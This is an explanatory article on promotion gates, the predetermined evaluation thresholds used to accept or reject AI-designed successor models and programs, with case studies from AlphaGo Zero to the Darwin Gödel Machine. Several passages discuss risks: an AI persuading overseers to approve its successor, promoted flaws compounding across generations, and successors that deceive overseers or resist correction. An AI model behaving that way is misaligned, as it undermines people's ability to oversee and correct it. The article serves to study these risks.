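# Gating AI-designed successor models and algorithms on predetermined evaluation thresholds

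## What a promotion gate is and why AI research relies on them

A promotion gate is a rule under which a new version of an AI system, or of part of one, replaces the current version if its evaluation results reach a threshold that people set before the evaluation, and is rejected otherwise. Software teams have long run similar automatic checks before a release. Such checks matter more in AI research now because AI systems write many of the new versions themselves, often faster than anyone could read them.

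### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical example, a company has a small program that reads scanned invoices and extracts the amount due. The program in use is the incumbent. The company gives a language model the program's code and a list of recent mistakes, and asks for a better version. The language model is the proposer, and the rewritten program is a candidate.

An evaluator, here a short script, runs the candidate on 500 invoices whose correct amounts the company already knows. These invoices are the selection set, the tasks whose results decide promotions. The incumbent gets 412 right and the candidate gets 431. The company had set the threshold beforehand: a candidate must get at least ten more right than the incumbent. The promotion gate is the line of code that applies this threshold. The candidate got 19 more right, so it passes and becomes the successor, which makes it the new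 incumbent. The next turn starts from its code, and the next candidate needs at least 441. If that candidate gets 436, the gate rejects it and the program that scored 431 stays in use.

The company cares mainly about the invoices that will arrive next year, and the score on those 500 is a proxy for performance on them. So a careful company also keeps a held-out set, a second batch of invoices that it doesn't use to propose or select candidates, and uses it to check whether the gain of 19 was real.

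This can work even if the proposer isn't brilliant. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, computer scientist Conitzer (2026) notes that researchers sometimes find a good idea just by trying many things. Conitzer also ran a small version of the loop as an ordinary user, asking an AI system to train as large a language model as it could in its computing environment. One general prompt was enough to get the system to do this. When asked to improve the model, the system tried and evaluated a range of changes, apparently with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that made it, as expected given how little computing power an ordinary user gets.

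### What a gate can promote

The invoice reader is a program, so the evaluator can test it by running the code and scoring the output. An architecture is harder to test because it only specifies a neural network's layers and their connections, which are fixed before any training. To get a score, the evaluator has to train a network with that architecture. This is usually a small network, to save money, and the score then describes that small network.

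A harness is the set of prompts, tools, rules and code around a fixed model that makes it work as an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps. Much recent work on self-improving agents changes only the harness. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) lists several such self-improvement loops. In one, an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent and keeps the changes that pass held-out benchmarks.

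The most expensive thing to promote is a trained model, the billions of numbers that a long training run produces. Nobody makes hundreds of full-size models and keeps the best, so developers do most of the selection earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test the idea at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and then merge the winning ideas into a core training run. One new model may therefore contain the results of many small promotions.

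It also matters whether the promoted system helps to make the next candidate, as a research agent can and an invoice reader does not. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some companies apply the term to any contribution by AI to improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a more useful test, which is that the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for further improvement. By that test, the loop can include agents, people and automated evaluators, and doesn't require a single AI to rewrite itself.

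*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback mathematically. In the model, *x*(*t*) is AI capability at time *t*, and *a*(*x*, *t*) is the gain that stronger capability would bring to later research if nothing got in the way. Only part of *a* may survive the development pipeline, and that part arrives after a delay τ. The hardness of the frontier, σ, counteracts the gain and is the rate at which further improvement gets less productive as capability advances. A promotion gate is one stage of the pipeline. A strict gate discards some of the gain, and a slow one lengthens τ. In this model, the loop can be largely closed while people still take a substantial part, provided that they evaluate and integrate AI contributions efficiently.

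### Why people fix the threshold first

The most obvious reason to use a gate is speed, because it produces a decision as soon as the evaluation ends. OpenAI calculated that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. If a person had to judge each small change on its merits, the reviews would soon take longer than the work itself.

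A fixed rule also makes results comparable. The scores of 431 and 436 can be compared because both programs read the same invoices and were scored the same way. If the second candidate had been given an easier batch, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the program.

Teams are also tempted to bend a decision after seeing the result. Suppose a candidate gets 420 invoices right, only eight more than the incumbent and too few to pass. Someone argues that six of its errors should hardly count because they came from smudged scans, so the team drops those six invoices. The incumbent had read four of them correctly, so its score falls to 408, the lead grows to 12 and the candidate passes. No one has lied, and the complaint about the scans may be fair, but the team looked for it only because the candidate had failed. The temptation is much stronger after a costly training run or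 when a competitor is about to release a model. Medical researchers name the main outcome of a trial before it starts to guard against the same temptation.

An AI proposer adds another source of pressure by arguing for its own proposal. Conitzer worries that if AI does the work and humans approve the steps, the humans may at some point have trouble following the process and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple tool in a familiar setting, engineers will find it even harder to resist a superhuman system's case for its successor. Whether the successor meets a numerical threshold does not depend on how well anyone argues for it.

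Fixing a threshold in advance makes a gate rigid, because the threshold cannot account for a problem that someone notices later. This seems a good reason for people to keep a veto over the largest decisions, even when they leave the small ones to a gate.

### Rejecting the good and accepting the bad

A gate can err by rejecting a candidate that is a real improvement. It can also err by accepting one that is no better than the incumbent on the underlying distribution of tasks, which is called a false promotion, or one that is better at the measured task but harmful in a way the score doesn't measure.

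Chance alone can cause many wrong promotion decisions. Suppose a rewrite of the invoice reader changes the outcome on 50 of the 500 invoices, with one program right and the other wrong on each. If the rewrite is no better overall, each of the 50 is a coin toss, and it has about a one in ten chance of reaching the required lead of ten, which takes at least 30 wins. If the rewrite is better and wins 60% of such invoices in the long run, it will still miss the threshold about 44% of the time. Raising the required lead from 10 to 16 cuts the chance of promoting the rewrite that is no better to less than 2%, but the better one then fails about three times in four. For a given amount of testing, a stricter threshold reduces false promotions but increases missed improvements, and reducing both requires more or better evidence.

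Wrongly accepting a candidate usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. After a wrong rejection, the incumbent stays in place, people already know how it behaves, and the proposer may well come up with the same idea again. But later candidates are edits of the accepted version, so if it was accepted wrongly, they inherit its flaws. If it passed by luck, its score may also become the mark that real improvements have to beat. Errors in research spread similarly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) recounts that in October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, part of a release of mathematical results from an internal model, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

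The damage can compound when the successor designs the next candidate. Suppose the company promotes a new version of its proposer that tends to write code that hides error messages, which doesn't lower the score. The habit can then turn up in every program it writes, including any program meant to become the next proposer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* says more generally that the larger the share of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. The risk also accumulates with each promotion. If each promotion independently has a 2% chance of letting a harmful flaw through, the chance of at least one such flaw over 50 promotions is about 64%. If a flawed successor also produces more flawed candidates, the first flaw is likely to be followed by others.

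### How much of the research AI now does

How seriously to take that compounding depends on how much of the design work AI systems do. The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. By its estimates, which The Rundown AI summarises, agents in October completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The researchers had meanwhile changed what they delegated, so, as with the easier batch of invoices, better models and better choices of task could both explain the rise.

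The averages hide large differences between kinds of work, hence the "jagged frontier" in the title. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve writing code that runs trained models.

The volume of work is growing very fast. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October that had risen to $2,400. This fits the estimate in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. Running time is a poor measure of the output's value, though,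 and OpenAI's researchers complained in interviews about "AI slop" and the agents' research judgment.

People still do most of the judging. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work in September, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. Staff set the priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Agents therefore do much of the work of building and testing candidates, while people still decide the largest promotions. That division may not last, however. The researchers interviewed for the November report credited humans with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage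 of training, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. It estimated this share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate is based partly on Claude's own ratings. The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance likely explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment and that the gains may not carry over to research with vaguer goals. Even so, these measurements make it hard to treat the AI proposer as hypothetical.

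### The catastrophic concern

Every successor in a long chain may fairly pass its test and beat its incumbent, and the chain may still end in a very capable system with dangerous properties that no test measured. Such a system might deceive its overseers or resist correction. A gate selects for the score, so properties that the score leaves out can change unchecked. Faster progress makes this worse, since it could outpace the work of measuring capabilities and testing safeguards, as the AI Security Institute warns. OpenAI wrote in September that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. It is far from settled that the process will run away, and Conitzer says it could instead fizzle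 out and leave somewhat better AI of a familiar kind. At an AI safety event in October 2026, Conitzer was in a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting such a process would make sense. The conditions in the group's spreadsheet ranged from fewer security holes in computer systems to a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with human good. Conitzer attributes this range to members having different outcomes in mind, which is a problem for gating because it is difficult to set a threshold for a danger that nobody has yet managed to describe.

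## How existing systems decide which candidate to keep

The invoice company promotes a program if it gets at least ten more answers right than the incumbent. Research systems use different rules. One requires a mathematical proof, several accept any improvement, however small, and some keep nearly every working candidate and use the score mainly to choose which ones to build on. The rule affects how often a system promotes the wrong candidate and the later consequences of a wrong decision.

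### Proof instead of a test

The strictest rule comes from theory. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with one piece of software that acts in its environment and another that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function *u*. Typically *u* is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life, and the axioms take the cost of computation into account. The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a rewriting program, called *switchprog*, and a proof. It continues until a proof establishes this statement:

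*u*(run *switchprog* now) > *u*(leave the code as it is)

The machine then runs *switchprog*, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side includes the value of waiting, because a machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A rewrite that slightly improves the current code therefore fails if waiting has a higher expected value. Schmidhuber shows that, as a result, any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, given its axioms and its initial way of searching. None of the practical gates below takes the value of waiting into account.

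A machine that accepts only rewrites it can prove are improvements will miss many good ones. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore some good rewrites. A real machine must also ignore those whose proofs it cannot find in the time and memory it has. Even when it finds a proof, the result is reliable only if the axioms describe the environment correctly.

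For today's AI systems nobody can write such axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains an extra tool. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. The practical way to find out is to run the new agent on some tasks and count its successes. Testing makes the gate usable but gives up the guarantee, because a candidate can pass by luck or because the tasks were a poor sample.

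### A match against the incumbent

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the gate that chose which version of the network played those games. In each iteration, the best network so far played 25,000 games. A training process adjusted the network to fit recent games and saved a copy every 1,000 steps as a candidate. Each candidate then played 400 games against the current best network. A candidate that won more than 55% of them became the new best network, generated the next training games and served as the opponent for later candidates.

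Silver and colleagues chose the margin "to avoid selecting on noise alone". If two players are equally strong and the games are independent, the candidate has about a 2% chance of winning more than 220 of the 400 games. The rule also rejected small improvements, since a candidate that would win 52% of games in the long run had only about a 10% chance of passing.

Neither mistake did much harm here. Training continued from the latest copy whether or not it had passed, so a real improvement that failed could pass a few thousand steps later. A candidate that passed by luck didn't leave an inflated score for later candidates to beat, as a lucky invoice reader would, because the next candidate played new games against it. The matches also took little computation. A three-day run of 700,000 training steps implies about 700 matches, or 280,000 games, compared with the 4.9 million games played to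 produce training data.

AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, dropped the gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a single network that is updated continually, with self-play always using the latest parameters. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because AlphaZero also stopped exploiting the symmetries of the Go board and its opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for only three days. But it shows that the gate wasn't essential. A plausible reason is that each training step changes the network only a little, and a network that gets worse soon plays games that expose the weakness to further training. An agent that rewrites its own code can't rely on this kind of recovery, because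 one bad edit can stop it from working at all.

### Ranking by a cheap score

In neural architecture search, the search procedure proposes an architecture, and the evaluator trains a network of that design briefly or at a reduced size. The evaluator then measures the network's accuracy on validation data not used in training. The search procedure uses the result to choose its next proposals. When the budget runs out, the researchers fully train the architecture with the highest validation accuracy, or the top few.

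The acceptance rule here is to keep the highest-ranked candidate in the batch, however small its lead. The ranking is based on a proxy, and proxies that take little compute can misrank candidates. Fully training several finalists gives some protection against this.

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch compares each candidate with a single incumbent, using a score that takes little compute. As *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes it, an agent edits one training script, trains a tiny language model for five minutes and checks one validation figure. The system keeps the change if the figure has improved and reverts it otherwise. The time limit makes the runs comparable and also penalises any change that slows training down. One graphics processor can run about 100 experiments overnight. The system kept 20 changes out of roughly 700 attempts. They cut the time needed to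 reach the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by 11%, and also helped a model twice as deep.

This gate has no margin, so a useless change can pass by luck. If none of the 700 changes had any effect and the validation figure varied only at random from run to run, about six would still have set a new best figure and been kept. Autoresearch kept 20, and the result on the deeper model is separate evidence that much of the gain was real, though some of the 20 may still do nothing.

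### Populations of programs

Autoresearch is a form of hill-climbing, a search that only moves to something better. Such a search gets stuck when every small change to the current design makes it worse, even if a quite different design would do much better. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which looks for better algorithms, tries to avoid this by keeping a population of programs.

AlphaEvolve's user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that in each cycle a language model alters one or more of the better programs, and a deterministic evaluator runs the result and scores it. Only correct programs that rank near the top go back into the database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on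 TPUs* (2026). The user can also order the tests by difficulty, so that a program reaches those that need more computation only after doing well on those that need less. *GAE* (2026) reports that OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, tests programs in the same kind of stages.

If the database kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. Many of these systems therefore use a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into the cells of a grid. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for finding documents, sorts programs by the length of their code and by how much it differs from the rest of the population. It puts a new program in a cell only if the cell is empty or the new program scores strictly higher than the one already there.

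Suppose the invoice company used ten bands for length and ten for difference, which makes 100 cells. A short program that read 405 invoices correctly would keep its place even if a program in another cell read 431, as long as nothing in its own cell did better. The system therefore keeps up to 100 programs, and each candidate has to beat only the one most like it. *GAE* points out that the total score across the grid can never fall under this rule. This is true of measured scores, but if the evaluator is noisy, a program that scored well by luck can hold its cell against better ones.

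*RankEvolve* also divides the population into separate islands, each with its own grid, and occasionally copies the top programs to neighbouring islands. This separation slows the spread of a bad idea that takes over one island. DeepEvolve, which adds automated literature research to AlphaEvolve's method, keeps at most 25 programs on five islands by default. It builds on the current island's best program with probability 0.7 and otherwise explores (*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, 2025).

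The score can also steer the search. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) applies OpenEvolve to an old problem in combinatorics, which is to place as many ones as possible in a grid of zeros without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine crossings. Each candidate program produces two grids. The first scores −1 if it breaks the rule. If it is valid and contains *c* ones, it scores *c*, or 2*c* if it matches the best grid found so far in the run, or 4*c* if it beats that grid. The second grid may break the rule, and earns up to half a point for breaking it less often than expected for its number of ones. This bonus affects the ranking only when first grids have the same score, so it rewards promising ideas without letting them outrank valid results. Every program stays in the population, and its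 score affects its chance of becoming a parent.

This search found the exact answer for three grid sizes, including 116 1s for an 11 by 21 grid, for less than $30 each. It needed no margin because the evaluator counts exactly, so a grid with just one more 1 is better. A valid grid with 116 1s also proves that 116 is possible, which is close to Schmidhuber's standard. Few things that AI researchers want to improve have such an evaluator. Even where one exists, the code around it may have flaws that a program can exploit. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a second agent to look for and reject such programs.

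### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) brings the population method to agents that rewrite themselves. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and a simple harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The language model never changes, so every candidate is a new harness. In each iteration:

1. The system draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
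2. A separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed, including the results of tests that the parent couldn't see, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The evaluator tries the child on 10 coding tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

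A child only needs to function to join the archive, even if it performs worse than its parent. The score matters at two other points.

It affects the choice of parents. If an agent solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its weight in the draw is

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scorers, and the second favours agents that the search has not yet explored much. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. After nine working children its weight is down to 0.05, and the two are almost level. Any agent with less than a perfect score keeps some chance of selection.

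An agent's score also determines how much testing it gets. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from public software projects, working agents get 50 more tasks after the first 10. Those that solve over 40% of the 60 and rank among the top two in the archive get another 140. Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose the 40% threshold based on how noisy the scores were in early runs. Testing in stages saves a lot of money, since 60 tasks cost about $350. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which agents that solve none of the first 10 tasks drop out and only the two best reach the full benchmark.

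Over 80 iterations using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The system found better ways to view and edit files, and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose among them. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best agent's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points rather than 24. Some shrinkage is normal when a system picks the highest of many noisy scores, and the larger test gives the better estimate.

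The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With the same model, the agent from the Polyglot run solved 36.8% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent.

The published logs do not show that the scores rose because the agents diagnosed their failures and fixed them. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, compared how often a child repaired the failure behind its proposal with how often it repaired the parent's other failures. If diagnosis helps, the first rate should be higher, but across 145 modifications it was 8.3%, compared with 11.6% for the other failures. A typical edit in the SWE-bench run fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six.

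He simulated edits that varied as much as the real ones but had an average effect of zero. When the DGM's selection rules were applied to these edits, the median best score was still 51%, compared with 50.0% for the real system. The simulations took their settings from the same logs, so they show only that selection is enough to explain the rise. The gains can still be real, since edits can help by chance, but the acceptance rule may account for much of the improvement that one would be inclined to credit to the proposer. The agents did show one measurable strength in editing themselves, as 49% of their attempts on SWE-bench produced a working child, compared with 33% when the original agent made all the edits.

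### Hyperagents

The DGM uses a fixed procedure, designed for coding, to turn failures into proposed changes. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that procedure inside the program that the system may edit. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The archive and parent selection stay much the same as in the DGM.

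The main changes to the gate are in the tasks it uses. On tasks where the agent must imitate human judgments, such as predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, agents could easily overfit the examples they learn from, so the system uses scores from a separate validation set to guide parent selection. It uses a held-out set only for a final test of the best agents. When the system works on two kinds of task in one run, such as reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, an agent that fails the small first test in either gets no further testing and scores zero on all the remaining tasks in both.

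Five runs of 100 iterations each raised held-out scores from 0.0 to a median of 0.710 on paper review, and from 0.060 to a median of 0.372 on designing rewards for a simulated robot. The first agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the early progress came from learning to format answers correctly. In these main experiments, the hyperagents could not edit the evaluation or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the system change that rule only in preliminary trials.

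### An automated reviewer as the gate

AI-scientist pipelines also use paper review to judge their own output. Language models propose a research idea, write and run the experiments, and draft a paper. An automated reviewer, a language model instructed to referee papers, then rates the draft. When the rating acts as the gate, drafts above a cut-off go forward, and the rest stop there or go back for revision.

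The gate can be only as good as the reviewer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used the reviewer from one such pipeline, The AI Scientist-v2, as a baseline in their paper-review test. It matched the decisions of machine learning conferences on 63% of papers. Human referees often disagree too, so 100% is not a realistic target, and matching a decision is not the same as writing a good review. Still, a gate that differs from the conference on more than a third of papers will pass many drafts that the conference would have rejected. The evolved reviewers had a higher median, 71%, but its 95% confidence interval, 59% to 75%, includes the older reviewer's 63%.

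A reviewer's errors are also harder to deal with than those of a Go match, where playing more games reduces the noise in the win rate. If a reviewer overrates confident writing, asking it again will produce the same mistake, and a proposer that learns from its ratings will write more confidently.

### What an archive changes

When a system keeps only a single incumbent, a rejected candidate is lost unless the proposer happens to have the same idea again. The invoice reader that scored 436 when it needed 441 was discarded, but an archive would have kept it as a possible parent. This matters when an improvement takes two steps and the first lowers the score. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents, and a gate that accepted only improvements would have rejected both. Sakana AI helped to build the system, and its account, *The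 Darwin Gödel Machine*, credits some weaker ancestors with features that led to later breakthroughs.

How much an archive helps is less certain. Without one, the DGM reached 23.0% on SWE-bench and 14.0% on Polyglot. But that version always continued from its latest working agent, even when the score had dropped, so it lacked a gate as well as an archive. The same applies to hyperagents, which made little progress when each new agent automatically replaced the last. A fairer comparison is with a greedy version of the DGM that always builds on the agent with the highest score. It reached 39.7% and 30.0% on the same benchmarks, against 50.0% and 38.0% for the full system.

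On SWE-bench, chance could explain that difference of about ten points, since the best scores in He's simulations of the full system mostly fell between 37% and 65%. The Polyglot result is stronger because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the greedy version's 30.0% is well outside the usual range. *CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some support from program search. It compared MAP-Elites with a simple rule that admits a new program if it beats the worst one in a size-limited population, and only the MAP-Elites versions surpassed AlphaEvolve's results.

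An archive also makes wrongly accepting a candidate less damaging, because other lines of descent survive when one goes wrong. But the error lasts longer, because a flawed agent with a good score remains a possible parent for the rest of the run. Removing the flaw then requires finding all the agent's descendants, which the recorded family tree makes possible. An archive can also make a run more expensive. A full DGM run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version without an archive.

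An archive doesn't remove the need for a promotion gate. A company can store 80 agents, but it will usually deploy only one, and the obvious choice is the one with the highest score. That score is also the most likely to be inflated by luck, so choosing which agent to deploy requires a fresh test more than any earlier choice does.

| System | What it promotes | Score | Margin | Does it keep rejected or weaker candidates? |
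|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | A rewrite of its own code | Expected utility, by proof | Any provable gain over leaving the code as it is | No |
| AlphaGo Zero | A network that plays Go | Wins in 400 games against the incumbent | More than 55% | Not as players, but training continues from them |
| AlphaZero | The latest version of one network | None | None | It rejects nothing |
| Neural architecture search | A network design | Validation accuracy after cheap training | None, the highest rank wins | Usually only their scores |
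| Autoresearch | A change to a training script | One validation figure after five minutes | Any improvement | No, it reverts them |
| AlphaEvolve and similar systems | A program | The evaluator's score, often after easier tests | With MAP-Elites, any lead over the program in the same cell | Yes, if they are the best of their cell |
| AI-scientist pipelines | A research paper | An automated reviewer's rating | A cut-off that the operators choose | Varies |
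| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's harness | Share of coding tasks solved | None to enter the archive; over 40% and a top-two rank for the largest SWE-bench test | Yes, if they can still edit code |
| Hyperagents | An agent together with the code that improves it | Task score, on a validation set where one exists | None to enter the archive; a small first test before full evaluation | Yes |

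## Choosing a measure that predicts real performance

A fresh test corrects for luck, but it doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose that 450 of the company's 500 test invoices come from domestic suppliers and 50 from foreign ones. The incumbent reads 382 domestic and 30 foreign invoices correctly, for a total of 412. The candidate reads 410 and 21, for a total of 431, so the gate promotes it. If half of next year's invoices come from abroad, the candidate will read about 67% of them correctly, while the incumbent would have read about 72%. The gate chose the wrong program even though the count was accurate. Testing on 5,000 invoices in the same mix would make the company more confident in that choice.

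A proxy has to put the candidates in the right order, but it doesn't have to predict their real figures. An evaluation that scores every candidate 20 points too low is still a sound basis for promotion. Researchers often measure the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of candidate pairs that the rankings order the same way minus the share that they order differently. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, and a tau of 0 means the proxy does no better than a coin toss.

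### Architecture search and its misleading scores

Early neural architecture search trained every candidate in full, which took thousands of GPU-days. Later methods reduced the compute by training candidates briefly, using smaller networks, or sharing weights. With weight sharing, every possible architecture uses the same set of weights, so scoring thousands of candidates takes about as much compute as training one network.

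Short training runs can rank architectures incorrectly because architectures learn at different speeds. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, followed four architectures through a long training run on a language benchmark. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. After 300 passes over the data, all four had validation perplexities between 63.8 and 64.0, and the one found by DARTS, a leading search method, was last. After 3,600 passes it was second, and an architecture that had tied for second at 300 passes was last, with a test perplexity a full point higher than the winner's.

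Sharing weights between architectures makes their ranking even less reliable. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that rankings from shared weights were correlated with the true ranking, but the architecture they placed first was actually only 15th to 19th.

If the scores are this unreliable, a sophisticated search method may do little better than picking architectures at random. Earlier papers had tested this with as few as one or eight random architectures. Li and Talwalkar gave random search the same two GPU-days as DARTS and let it stop unpromising candidates early, so it evaluated more than 300. Its best architecture reached a test perplexity of 56.4, compared with 55.9 when they reran DARTS. Random search with shared weights reached 55.5 in one run and 56.5 in another, a larger gap than the one between random search and DARTS.

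Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they took eight architectures it had found and eight drawn at random from its search space, and trained them all in the same way. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the method's architectures did worse than the random average. On CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark, the best method gained 0.69 percentage points over random, while using a different training recipe changed accuracy by more than three points.

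Part of the explanation is that the candidates were nearly tied. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space, and all of them scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. When they trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds, the two rankings had a tau of 0.48, which means they disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Many methods search with shallow networks and then build a deeper one. Changing the depth gave a tau of 0.54 and moved some architectures 18 places, but retraining with a different seed changed the order about as much, so the low tau is not strong evidence against searching with shallow networks.

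Picking the wrong candidate from a near-tie loses little accuracy, but it wastes the search and gives the search method credit that belongs to whoever designed the search space and the training recipe. Anyone auditing a gate can check for this by fully training a few random candidates alongside the promoted one.

### Small models standing in for large ones

Developers of language models face the same problem, because they can afford to try most ideas only on small models. Sometimes changing a training setting makes the small runs better predictors. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used small models to rank recipes for training data. At standard learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, their rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with those of large models. At much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92.

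Other rankings do change with model size. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compared settings for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It tried the same nine configurations on models of five sizes. One configuration was the best at both 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters but almost the worst at 4 billion. The same configuration did fairly well at 8 billion, so a proxy closer in size to the target was not reliably safer. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) concludes that small experiments alone cannot establish whether their results carry over, so a few large ones are also needed.

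ASI-ARCH, an automated system for designing architectures, has such a check built in. As Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe it, language models propose new kinds of linear attention, a cheaper substitute for the mechanism that lets a Transformer relate distant parts of a text. The system trains each candidate at 20 million parameters and compares it with an existing design, DeltaNet, using this formula:

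fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + judge]

The two Δ terms are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark accuracy. The function σ flattens large values, so neither term can dominate. The last term is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as simplicity, efficiency and novelty.

In small-scale tests, 1,350 of 1,773 experiments produced a design that beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of these designs at 340 million parameters, where 105 (about 70%) beat the existing designs, and then trained the top five at 1.3 billion. Nobody knows how many good designs the small tests missed, because the rejected ones were never trained at a larger size.

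The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that the search used and by 0.29 points on six new ones. Xu and colleagues take the second figure as evidence against overfitting, although the gain shrank by more than half. It may have shrunk because the new benchmarks separate these designs less well. Mamba2, which humans designed without the search, beat DeltaNet by 0.71 points on the old benchmarks but scored 0.13 points below it on the new ones. At full size, one of the five finalists scored very slightly below DeltaNet on the old benchmarks.

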